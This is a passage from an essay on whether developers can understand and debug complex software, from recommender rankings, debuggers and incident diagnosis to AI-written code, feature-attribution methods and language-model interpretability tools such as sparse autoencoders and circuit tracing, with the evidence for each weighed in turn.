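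An operator running an A/B test that counted clicks and replies could have judged the same ranking a success. Milli and colleagues found the problem by measuring whether people wanted what they were shown, which any operator could do. They also examined a ranking based on users' stated preferences, which contained less angry, partisan and hostile content but may have contained more that agreed with what the user already believed. A developer who measured only anger would have missed this possible increase and thought the problem was fully fixed.

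For a study of X published in August 2026, researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users through a browser extension and asked the users about their values. The ranking was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. Ziv Epstein of Stanford University, one of the researchers, attributed this to replies, which made up under 7 per cent of interactions but counted for much more than likes. People reply to posts that anger them, and the ranking then shows them more such posts. The effect was stronger for Democrats, and the researchers could not yet explain why. X may have more right-wing content, or Democrats may engage more with posts they disagree with.

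Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the company already knew about the problem. He wrote that the reply predictor contributed most to it, and that in July X multiplied the predictor's effect by 15 for posts from friends, which he said cut this kind of content by an order of magnitude. If he is right, X's staff found the cause of a fault in a large learned recommender and corrected it without having to understand the transformer. They could do this because the formula keeps replies separate from likes. The correction was a hand-written rule, of the kind X had claimed to be mostly removing.

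Nobody outside X has confirmed the improvement. Engadget's writer saw no sign of it in his own feed, though one person's feed is weak evidence either way. Anyone can look for the new multiplier in the August code, but researchers would have to collect users' feeds again to find out whether people now see fewer posts that enrage them.

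## Debuggers, logs and the understanding of ordinary software

Ordinary programs should be easier to understand than recommenders because people wrote every instruction, and anyone with the source code can read them. But Facebook's engineers had the source code too, and still needed months to find the bug behind the 2021 ranking failure. Large programs take too long to read, so programmers usually investigate a fault by running the program and watching what happens.

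### Asking a program why it did something

A programmer who sees the wrong thing on the screen normally guesses which code produced it. They test the guess by setting a breakpoint, which pauses the program at a chosen line so they can look at its values, or by adding an instruction that prints those values. Ko and Myers, in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*, cite earlier research in which programmers usually guessed wrong and spent a long time exploring unrelated code. Their tool, the Whyline, lets a programmer start from the output and ask why it appeared, or why something else didn't.

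They demonstrated it on a 500-line painting program whose red, green and blue sliders produced the wrong colours.

1. The programmer runs the program, draws a stroke that comes out in the wrong colour, and quits. Meanwhile the Whyline records the run, including which methods the program called, which branches it took and what values it assigned.
2. The programmer moves a time slider to the moment when the stroke appeared and clicks on the stroke. The Whyline shows a menu of questions, and the programmer picks the one about why the line has that colour.
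3. The Whyline works backwards through the recording. It follows data links, from a value to the code that calculated it, and control links, from an instruction to the condition or call that made it run. It draws the resulting chain of events on a timeline, beside the code.
4. The programmer asks where the colour value came from and arrives at the line that created it. That line uses the green slider to set the amount of blue.

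In an earlier study, people without the Whyline took a median of 10 minutes to find this fault, mostly by searching the code for the word "color".

"Why didn't" questions need a different method, because an event that never happened leaves nothing in the recording. The Whyline searches the code for ways the program could have reached the missing instruction, and shows which condition kept the program from reaching it. The search could take up to a minute, and people rarely asked such questions.

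Every link in a "why did" answer is an event in the recorded run, so the explanation is faithful, unlike the TikTok message about comments an account had never made.

To test the Whyline, Ko and Myers recruited 20 master's students in software engineering, with a median of 1.5 years of industry experience. Each student got two real bug reports from ArgoUML, a 150,000-line design program that none of them knew. Half used the Whyline and half used a breakpoint debugger with an otherwise identical interface. The students had 30 minutes per report to find the cause and recommend a change.

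The first report was a request to remove a checkbox that did nothing. All ten Whyline users succeeded, compared with three of the others, and they were about twice as fast. The second report was about a drop-down list that left out a class if another class had the same name. Four Whyline users solved it, and nobody in the other group did.

Two earlier trials also found that the Whyline helped people debug. *Designing the whyline*, as summarised in a 2004 abstract, found that the tool cut debugging time by nearly a factor of 8 in Alice, a simpler programming environment, and helped people complete 40 per cent more tasks. In *Debugging reinvented* (2008), which tested a single task, novices with the Whyline were twice as fast as experts without it.

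This is the best evidence for Karnofsky's view that a good interface can make a program's behaviour understandable. The trials were small, though, and the tool's inventors ran them. In the ArgoUML trial, nobody could edit the program, so the control group couldn't use the common strategy of changing the code to see what happens. Six of the ten Whyline users failed on the second bug.

Ko and Myers concluded that the Whyline helps people find the faulty method but often doesn't help them understand why it is faulty. In the second task, the program collected class names in a set, which discards duplicates. This is a fault only because the list should show both classes, and the recording doesn't include what the list should show. The tool also builds its questions from names in the code, so it depends on the programmers having chosen names that match what appears on the screen.

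The trials are also slight evidence against Karnofsky's belief that developers consistently build good interfaces for understanding their software. Ko and Myers wrote that millions of developers were working with little more than breakpoints and print statements.

### Following a fault through a large system

Ko and Myers analysed recordings because recording a program while debugging it live slowed it down too much. A large website may consist of hundreds of small programs, called microservices, that call one another over a network. Recording every event in these busy services would take far more computing power and storage, so engineers decide in advance what to keep. They mostly rely on three kinds of record.

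- Metrics are measurements taken at regular intervals, such as memory use, requests per minute or the rate of errors.
- Logs are lines of text, each with a time, that a program writes when it reaches certain points in its code.
- Traces follow a request from one service to the next. For each call, a trace gives the duration, whether it succeeded, and which earlier call led to it.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a fault in a demonstration online shop, and the example shows how people or programs can combine these records. Customers were getting errors from the shop's front end.

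1. Counting failed calls by service showed that many of them involved the shopping cart, whose error rate had risen from 0.017 to 0.325.
2. The cart's logs contained 609 lines about refused connections to the inventory service, compared with 43 in the period before.
3. The inventory service had been receiving about 1,450 requests a minute, and these had stopped.
4. Inventory was still answering requests at 01:59:22, and the cart's connections began to fail one second later.

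The inventory service reported no errors because no calls were reaching it. One automated method followed the failing calls from service to service, looking only at the calls each service received, and stopped at the cart service. A statistical method that looks for rising metrics ranked inventory's request count second to last out of 373 because the count had fallen.

Bi and colleagues counted "inventory" as the correct answer. The actual fault was a routing entry that no longer pointed to any running copy of the service, so an engineer who knew only the service's name would still have had to find that entry.

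### How long diagnosis takes

Companies record how quickly engineers restore a service, but these figures don't measure how often engineers understand what went wrong. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which an engineer could take tens of minutes to locate the cause of one incident. At Microsoft, attaching the right troubleshooting guide to incidents of the second-highest severity reduced the average time to mitigate them from about 18 hours to 13. In another study cited in the paper, engineers used established procedures of this kind to mitigate over 90 per cent of 152 high-severity incidents.

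These figures support a modest version of Karnofsky's claim, since engineers do keep very complicated systems running. But people can use a procedure successfully without knowing why it works. For example, restarting a program often clears a fault without revealing its cause.

Huang and colleagues also describe an incident at a large cloud provider in which the front end had become slow. The engineer on call saw that active database sessions had dropped from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Thirty minutes later, a colleague reported that fixing the database hadn't helped. The problem was in another container (an isolated unit that runs part of the software), where processor use had jumped from 1.6 to 98 per cent. Restarting the container restored normal service.

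The first explanation fitted the display but was wrong, and the engineer found this out only by changing the supposed cause. Six days later the same engineer got a similar alert, checked the container's processor first and quickly fixed the problem. They had learned from experience that database sessions in this system fluctuate under load and don't mean much by themselves, which someone seeing the display for the first time wouldn't know.

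### Language models as investigators

Language models now do some of this work. Microsoft's *OpenRCA*, released in January 2025, is a test built from 335 failures in three business systems, with over 68 gigabytes of logs, metrics and traces. The best system at the time got 11.34 per cent right. In 2026 Huang and colleagues ran OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, Codex, with the model GPT-5.5, and it got 44.9 per cent right without special preparation for diagnosis.

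Scores on a newer test are much higher. Bi and colleagues collected 90 failures from eight public datasets and checked how often a system's first answer named a faulty component. On average, Codex scored 77 per cent with mid-tier models. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol it scored 87 per cent, and almost 89 when given more time to reason. The best of the older statistical methods scored 39 per cent.

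Specialised agents that followed procedures written in advance did worse than simpler ones that let the model decide what to look at. In the inventory case, one specialised agent's procedure had no step for reading logs, and the agent blamed the cart. Fixed displays can also leave out what matters, because their designers have to guess what that will be.

The 87 per cent isn't comparable with the earlier OpenRCA scores. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), OpenRCA also requires the reason for the fault and the time it began. Bi and colleagues also left out failures that had several faults at once, or whose records contained no evidence of the cause. This makes the test fair, but engineers can't exclude such failures. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that many of the older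 datasets are easy for another reason. The faulty service usually has the most obvious symptoms, so simple correlation is enough to identify it.

A correct answer can also come with a bad explanation. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 500 cases for *OpenRCA 2.0* by deliberately causing faults, so that they could trace how each one spread from its source to the visible symptom. On average, the 11 models they tested named at least one faulty service in 76.0 per cent of cases, but also connected it to the symptom by a real path in only 61.5 per cent of cases. So about a fifth of the diagnoses that named a faulty service lacked a sound explanation. The models identified the exact set of causes in only 20.7 per cent of cases.

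Programs that repair code have a similar problem. *DataTrace* (2026) cites AgentLens, a project in which 0.5 to 23.2 per cent of successful repairs, depending on the model, came from a chaotic or unverified process. An engineer reading only the final answer can't tell these from repairs based on a correct diagnosis.

A stricter test is to have the system fix the fault, then rerun the software. Dhatri C and Yashwanth tested six models this way in *Executable Ground Truth*. Three reasoning models each fixed all five incidents, and the other three models fixed one each. Five incidents are too few to show much about reliability, but the method tests the fix itself rather than anyone's opinion of the explanation.

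### When part of the program is learned

All of these methods work less well when the software contains a trained model. Suppose a programmer could use a Whyline to ask why the winning Netflix ensemble predicted 3.9 stars for a film. The tool could accurately trace the prediction back through thousands of additions and multiplications to the learned factors. But training produced those factors, so the programmer would probably find no incorrect line of code to change.

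Logs and metrics also help less with models. The shop's cart logged an error when it couldn't reach the inventory service. But a model that makes a bad prediction usually takes the normal amount of time and returns a number in the normal range, so nothing in the logs or metrics marks the prediction as a failure.

Correcting a model is harder too. In 2015 D. Sculley and colleagues at Google wrote that in machine-learning systems "changing anything changes everything". Because a model combines its inputs, a change to one can alter the importance of the rest.

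For example, suppose a shop forecasts ice-cream sales from two thermometers, A and B. Actual sales are ten times the temperature. Thermometer B has always read 2 degrees too high, and training has produced this formula:

forecast = 5A + 5B − 10

A penalty on large weights favours splitting the effect evenly, because 5² + 5² is less than 10². The −10 cancels thermometer B's error, so at 20 degrees the forecast is 100 + 110 − 10 = 200, which is correct.

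Then an engineer repairs thermometer B. It now correctly reads 20, but the forecast drops to 190, which is wrong. If the engineer next removes thermometer A as a duplicate and retrains the model, the weight on B doubles from 5 to 10, although B is the same instrument in the same place. The weight changes because it depends on the model's other inputs as well as on B.

Anyone can work this out on paper for two inputs, but when there are thousands, and other models use the forecast as an input, an engineer has to retrain the system and measure what happens. Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience at Google and didn't measure how often such changes cause trouble. They suggested ways to limit the trouble, such as keeping models separate and watching for sudden changes in predictions. X's reported fix for posts that enrage people relied on a similar separation, between replies and likes.

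Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, used the term "intellectual debt" in 2019 for what people take on when they use an answer that works before anyone can explain it. One of his examples was aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades without knowing how it worked. They could do so fairly safely because many patients had taken it. Zittrain was more worried about machine-learning systems that feed into one another, because people may have tested each system but have no theory to predict what the combination will do. The Netflix Prize teams did this on a small scale when they used the number of films a viewer rated in a day before they had any idea why it helped.

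### Code that AI writes

Developers can now take on a similar debt with ordinary code if they have a language model write a program and nobody reads it, even though the code is still readable.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of changes each engineer completed. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of changes as AI-authored and had roughly reached its goal.

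Each reviewer was then handling about twice as many changes. Within months of the announcement, automated reviews covered more changes than human reviews, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. But the rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat.

The flat rates are good evidence that the company wasn't shipping obviously worse code, but weaker evidence about how well people understood it. People also review code to learn what their colleagues have built, and a team could lose that knowledge long before an unusual failure made it matter. The rates also come from only one company, which had unlimited access to AI tools and was unusually enthusiastic about them.

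*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations that develop AI or have AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap vanished after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Reviewers were also writing fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of changes, including those with no sign of AI use.

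A more extreme case is Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the result. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, checked a copy of Anthropic's Claude Code in July and found it was running the Rust version of Bun.

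At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and the finished change added over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 2,000 hours to read that, or about a working year. Sumner read samples of the output and watched for problems. When he found one, he changed the instructions that had produced the code instead of fixing the code by hand. For the rest, he relied on a test suite with a million checks and on other copies of Claude that reviewed every line.

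These reviewers saw only the change, and Sumner told them to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a piece of memory to a library that would need it later, then released the memory immediately. The compiler had accepted this, but a reviewer pointed out that the library would use the memory after it had been released, and then release it a second time.

This is very close to Karnofsky's loop, except that a person did little of the inspecting. The port also had advantages that most projects lack. The old program defined what the new one should do, and Sumner kept its structure so that his team could still find their way around. The tests already existed, although they hadn't prevented the memory faults that led him to attempt the port. He chose Rust partly because its compiler rejects many such faults before the program runs. This is a small step towards the proof-first approach,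 but Rust also lets programmers exempt code from some of the checks by marking it "unsafe", and the port still contained some unsafe code.

Research on whether developers understand AI-written code is mixed. Some work cited by He and colleagues found that AI-generated code weakened developers' understanding and sense of ownership. They also cite a controlled experiment that found no penalty when new developers later extended code written with AI's help. The experiment is closer to the correction test because it measured whether people could change the code. It doesn't cover a program as large as Bun, where the difficulty may be knowing which of a million lines to change.

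### Asking the AI to explain

Someone who doesn't understand a piece of code can ask a language model about it, including code that the model wrote. This could more than make up for the loss of human review. Many human-written programs have little documentation, and the programmers may have left the company years ago. A model can read a whole file in seconds and answer any number of questions about it. In one of Bi and colleagues' set-ups, GPT-6.1 Sol searched the records in 45 seconds per incident and named the right component 86 per cent of the time.

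But the answer may be wrong. Fang and colleagues found that a model can name the right component and still wrongly explain how it caused the failure. The Whyline avoids this by taking its causal links from a recording of the program's run. A language model generates its explanation as text, so somebody has to check it. Checking with a second model helps, as it did with Bun, but two copies of the same model may miss the same errors.

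Explanations of ordinary code are often easy to check. A developer can ask the model for a test that fails because of the supposed fault, remove the fault, and see whether the test passes. They can also compare the explanation with a recording of the run. They can do both without having written the code or read most of it. But each check covers only one fault at a time, and a developer who has fixed a hundred faults this way may still be unable to predict what the program will do in a new situation.

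## Explanation methods for trained models

Since Yudkowsky's challenge in 2012, researchers have published many tools for finding out why a neural network classified something as it did. Most use feature attribution, which scores how much each input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a detail on a loan application, contributed to a particular output. A list of scores is short enough to read, unlike a full and faithful record of the network's arithmetic, but it leaves out most of the calculation.

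### How the tools calculate a score

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains a single output of a complicated model, such as a network's label of "wolf" for a photograph, by fitting a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour on similar inputs.

1. The program makes many copies of the photograph, each with different patches greyed out.
2. It runs the network on every copy and records the probability of "wolf".
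3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. It fits a linear formula, which estimates the probability by adding up one number for each visible patch.
5. It highlights the patches with the largest numbers.

A saliency map colours each pixel according to its gradient, which is how fast the model's output changes when that pixel changes slightly. The gradient is quick to compute, but it describes only tiny changes, so it may not predict the effect of a larger one, such as covering up the background. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the image with random noise added. Another, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

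SHAP uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing winnings among players who cooperate. The players here are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and its output for some baseline. If there are n inputs, the share of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a group of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and the sum covers every such group. v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have their real values. The formula gives the average change in the output when i is added, over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. With 30 inputs, each input has more than 500 million such groups, so SHAP estimates the answer from a sample. The inputs outside S still need values, which SHAP normally takes from the training data.

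### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose one bank approves a loan only if the applicant has a steady job (A) and a deposit (B), while another approves it if the applicant has either. The output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the baseline is an applicant with neither.

| The applicant has | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| only the job | 0 | 1 |
| only the deposit | 0 | 1 |
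| both | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs, both weights in the formula are ½. For an applicant with both a job and a deposit, the job's share at the first bank is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5. At the second bank it is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5. The deposit also gets 0.5 at each bank, so the two explanations are identical, even though the first bank would refuse the loan if the applicant lost the job and the second would still approve it.

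LIME can distinguish the two banks because it gives more weight to applicants who resemble the real one. If an applicant who differs in one input counts a quarter as much as the real applicant, and one who differs in both counts a sixteenth as much, the best linear fit gives each input a coefficient of 0.8 at the first bank and 0.2 at the second.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for inputs that can take many values, such as income. The result applies to any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if it scores each input separately when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input.

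Completeness can make a score misleading even when a model has only one input. Suppose a model predicts from income alone that an applicant has a 0.6 chance of repaying a loan, and the average prediction for the baseline is also 0.6. Completeness requires the score for income to equal the difference between the two, which is 0, even if a slightly higher income would sharply increase the prediction. Changing the model's predictions for people with very different incomes could also raise or lower the score without changing the prediction for this applicant.

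Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for ordinary neural networks and other flexible models, any score is compatible with any behaviour near the example. If a test based only on the score catches 90 per cent of dependences whatever the model, it will also give a false alarm at least 90 per cent of the time for some model without the dependence, which is no better than guessing.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods might work better on the models people train. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the scores to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The image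 test was harsh because it tested single pixels, while people usually look at whole regions of a heat map.

Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. They calculated that, for a model with ten inputs and an output that can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would catch more than 90 per cent of meaningful dependences with no false alarms. This supports Karnofsky's idea of a tool that answers questions about a program's behaviour, provided the question is precise.

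### Faults that explanations exposed

In a well-known demonstration from 2016, LIME highlighted the snow in the background of pictures that a network had labelled as wolves. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar fault at a company that used video to detect drivers' facial expressions. The company trained one model to recognise smiles and another, on the same data, to recognise raised cheeks, but the cheek model relied on the mouth. People often raise their cheeks when they smile, so the model could give the right answer for the wrong reason. An engineer can see the mistake from a few heat maps without knowing the network's internal calculations.

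The company's engineers could review the maps for one video but not for 100 million frames. Averaging the maps was no use because a given pixel doesn't always show the same part of the face.

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists who didn't yet use explanation tools, and the rest discussed how their organisations used them. Feature attribution was the most common technique, usually with Shapley values. Engineers mostly used it to debug models or check them before release, and organisations seldom showed the results to the people affected by the decisions. One insurer tried a different method, which ranks past customers by their influence on a prediction, and found that the same few unusual drivers ranked highly for everyone.

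The interviews are good evidence that engineers find these tools useful, but they don't show how many faults the engineers missed. Organisations also tended to judge an explanation by whether it matched an expert's intuition. At financial institutions, for example, risk analysts used Shapley values to confirm that a model relied on the same information a person would. That check can catch an absurd model, but a false explanation that sounds sensible will pass it.

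### Faults that researchers planted

To measure how often people miss a fault, researchers need models with known faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then sorted backgrounds with no animal in them into "bird" and "dog" with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The attribution methods correctly highlighted the backgrounds.

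The methods were less useful for other faults. When the researchers gave some training pictures the wrong labels, the heat maps for those pictures looked much the same as they did with the right labels. One family of methods produced maps that didn't depend on the network's upper layers, so those maps can't reveal a fault there.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that recognise animals. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. When the heat maps were made with plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most testers noticed that the faulty model's maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended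 it. The testers more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

The paper concludes that people failed to identify defective models from the maps. That seems a little harsh, given the drop from 4 to 2, but a median of 2 still means many people were unsure about a model that only recognised the background.

A harder test is whether people can find a fault they don't know to look for. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models, including some that read hand or knee X-rays, to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Heat maps could reveal reliance on the tag if the investigator suspected it and chose an X-ray that had one. On X-rays without the tag, the heat maps showed no clear sign of this reliance.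 They mostly failed to reveal reliance on the blur even when the investigator knew about it, and they sometimes highlighted the tag in models that didn't use it.

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and told only some of them what kinds of fault to expect. Those who weren't warned gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5 if they saw only its predictions, and 3 if they also saw any of three types of explanation. The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only the group using TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the investigator has chosen in advance, such as the tag.

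Yudkowsky's example of the overwritten music collections has the same difficulty. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown faults, and proposes a way to score methods on this. But a program can measure differences between heat maps that may be too slight for an engineer to notice.

Professionals can also miss faults that are visible in a chart. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes how 11 data scientists examined a model that predicts whether someone has a high income. The researchers had planted errors in the data, such as changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at 38 in the charts. Four of the 11 identified this problem. One participant remarked on the spike, admitted to not knowing the reason, and concluded that it "makes sense".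 Only one of the 11 noticed that three categories of federal employee were really the same. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six issues in the study, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it just as ready to deploy as the others did. About two-thirds of all respondents rated it favourably for deployment.

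### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Newer work hasn't overturned these results. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) covers 3,735 interactions between people and AI with explanations based on Shapley values. The explanations did not improve analysts' performance but consistently made them more confident. That is arguably worse than no effect, since a more confident analyst has less reason to check further.

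Results vary between experiments partly because tasks differ in how much an explanation can add. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed earlier studies and measured how much explanations could improve on what people did unaided. In one task, people were not very good at detecting deception alone, so a good explanation could help a lot. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. This is sensible advice, and it might show that some tools that looked useless on the wrong task are useful on others.

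*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence that explanations help users as mixed, and notes that researchers rely heavily on computed scores and run user studies less often.

The user studies also vary in what they measure. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) presents a new variant of SHAP and reports a study in which 43 people saw only the part of a picture that an explanation had highlighted and guessed what the object was. They were right 89.7 per cent of the time with the new method and 91.7 per cent with Grad-CAM, an established type of heat map. Yet they chose the new method as the best explanation in 60.1 per cent of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2 per cent, so their preferences were a poor guide to how well each method helped them identify the object. The guessing test also favours explanations that make a model look sensible. If a network recognised wolves by the snow, a faithful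 map would show only snow, and people would guess wrong.

### Models that are readable from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop using post hoc explanations and build readable models instead. An explanation that matched a complicated model in every case could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a user usually can't tell which. She also disputed the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate.

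One readable type is the generalised additive model, or GAM:

output = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each function f in a generalized additive model (GAM) takes a single input, so a developer can plot it as a curve. The curves are the model itself, so they can't misrepresent it. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, a GAM had an accuracy of 0.907, compared with 0.904 for the less readable model that the other participants examined with SHAP. Participants also read the GAM's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts.

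A readable model can reveal faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a generalized additive model (GAM) that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which improved their chances, but the model did not account for the effect of that care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent home some of the patients most in need of treatment. With a GAM, doctors can see the faulty term and correct it directly.

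Rudin's argument is strongest for data like this, where each input means something. It is harder to apply to photographs, because no curve for a single pixel could show whether the picture contains a wolf. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton had also pointed out that a linear model can be hard to understand if it has many inputs or if its inputs are themselves complicated calculations. The company that monitored drivers compromised by using neural networks to detect things like yawns and closed eyes, and a simple model to combine them into a judgement of drowsiness. Anyone can read the simple model, but the yawn detector still has to be checked another way.

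Readability also doesn't guarantee that people will notice a mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with help from a model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two inputs or eight, with its formula either shown or hidden, and the fifth had no model. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions.

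People first guessed what the model would predict, which is a direct test of understanding. Those who saw the formula with two inputs did best, and those who saw the one with eight did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment in which heat maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images.

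The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, had the same result. The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, and an estate agent might have spotted the problem at once.

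Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they learned about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared for participants who also saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments. The researchers could write that note because they had chosen the apartments. A program that wrote such notes would have to check combinations of inputs, since one bedroom and three bathrooms are unusual only together.

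## Reading the internals and the reasoning of language models

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude takes in a passage of text, repeatedly predicts what comes next, and can answer questions its developers never thought of. It has no short list of inputs that a developer could score with SHAP or plot as curves. Developers can investigate why it gave an answer in two other ways. They can study what the trained model computes internally, which is called interpretability, or they can read its chain of thought, the reasoning text that many recent models write before their answer.

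### Turning activations into features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. A single number in the list rarely corresponds to one idea. The usual explanation is that the model has to represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so it represents each concept as a direction, a particular combination of numbers.

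A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network that tries to find those directions.

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer.
2. They train the SAE to turn each activation x into a much longer list of features f, none of them negative, and to rebuild x from the list. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣf, where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first term is the rebuilding error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero.
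3. For each feature, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most and writes a label.
4. To test the label, researchers change the feature's value, put the altered activation back into the model and see how the output changes.

The penalty helps with a problem in the Netflix Prize models, where rotating the axes changed every factor but no prediction. Suppose an activation is (1.2, 1.6), and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly from 1.2 of the first and 1.6 of the second, a total of 2.8, or from 2 of the third alone. The penalty favours the third feature because its total is lower. This is the right choice only if the model uses few concepts at a time.

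In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a feature in one version of Claude that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised the feature's activation far above its normal range, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects the output as its label suggests, but it doesn't rule out that the model also represents the bridge elsewhere.

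SAEs also lose information. In the same year, OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power.

### Linking features into a circuit

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published circuit tracing, a method meant to explain how a model got from a question to an answer, one prompt at a time. A list of active features doesn't explain this. They replaced part of each layer with a substitute that calculates the layer's output from sparse features. They also held fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. A feature's direct contribution to a later one is then its value times a weight, so a value of 3 and a weight of 0.5 give a contribution of 1.5. The researchers' program draws the features as points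 and the largest contributions as links.

For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram linked "Dallas" to "Texas" and "Texas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The diagram therefore passed a causal test, and many explanation tools are never tested this way.

But the substitute chose the same next token as the original model only about half the time, so the diagrams include error terms for whatever it misses. The researchers said they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that each diagram took hours to understand, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The diagrams also don't show why the model moved information from one token to another, because the researchers held attention fixed.

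### Words the model is ready to say

A newer method looks only for the part of an activation that the model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to an activation affects the model's current and later outputs, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. For each layer this gives a matrix J, which they apply to an activation h:

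lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the result, W turns it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model normally applies these three steps to its final layer. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to produce.

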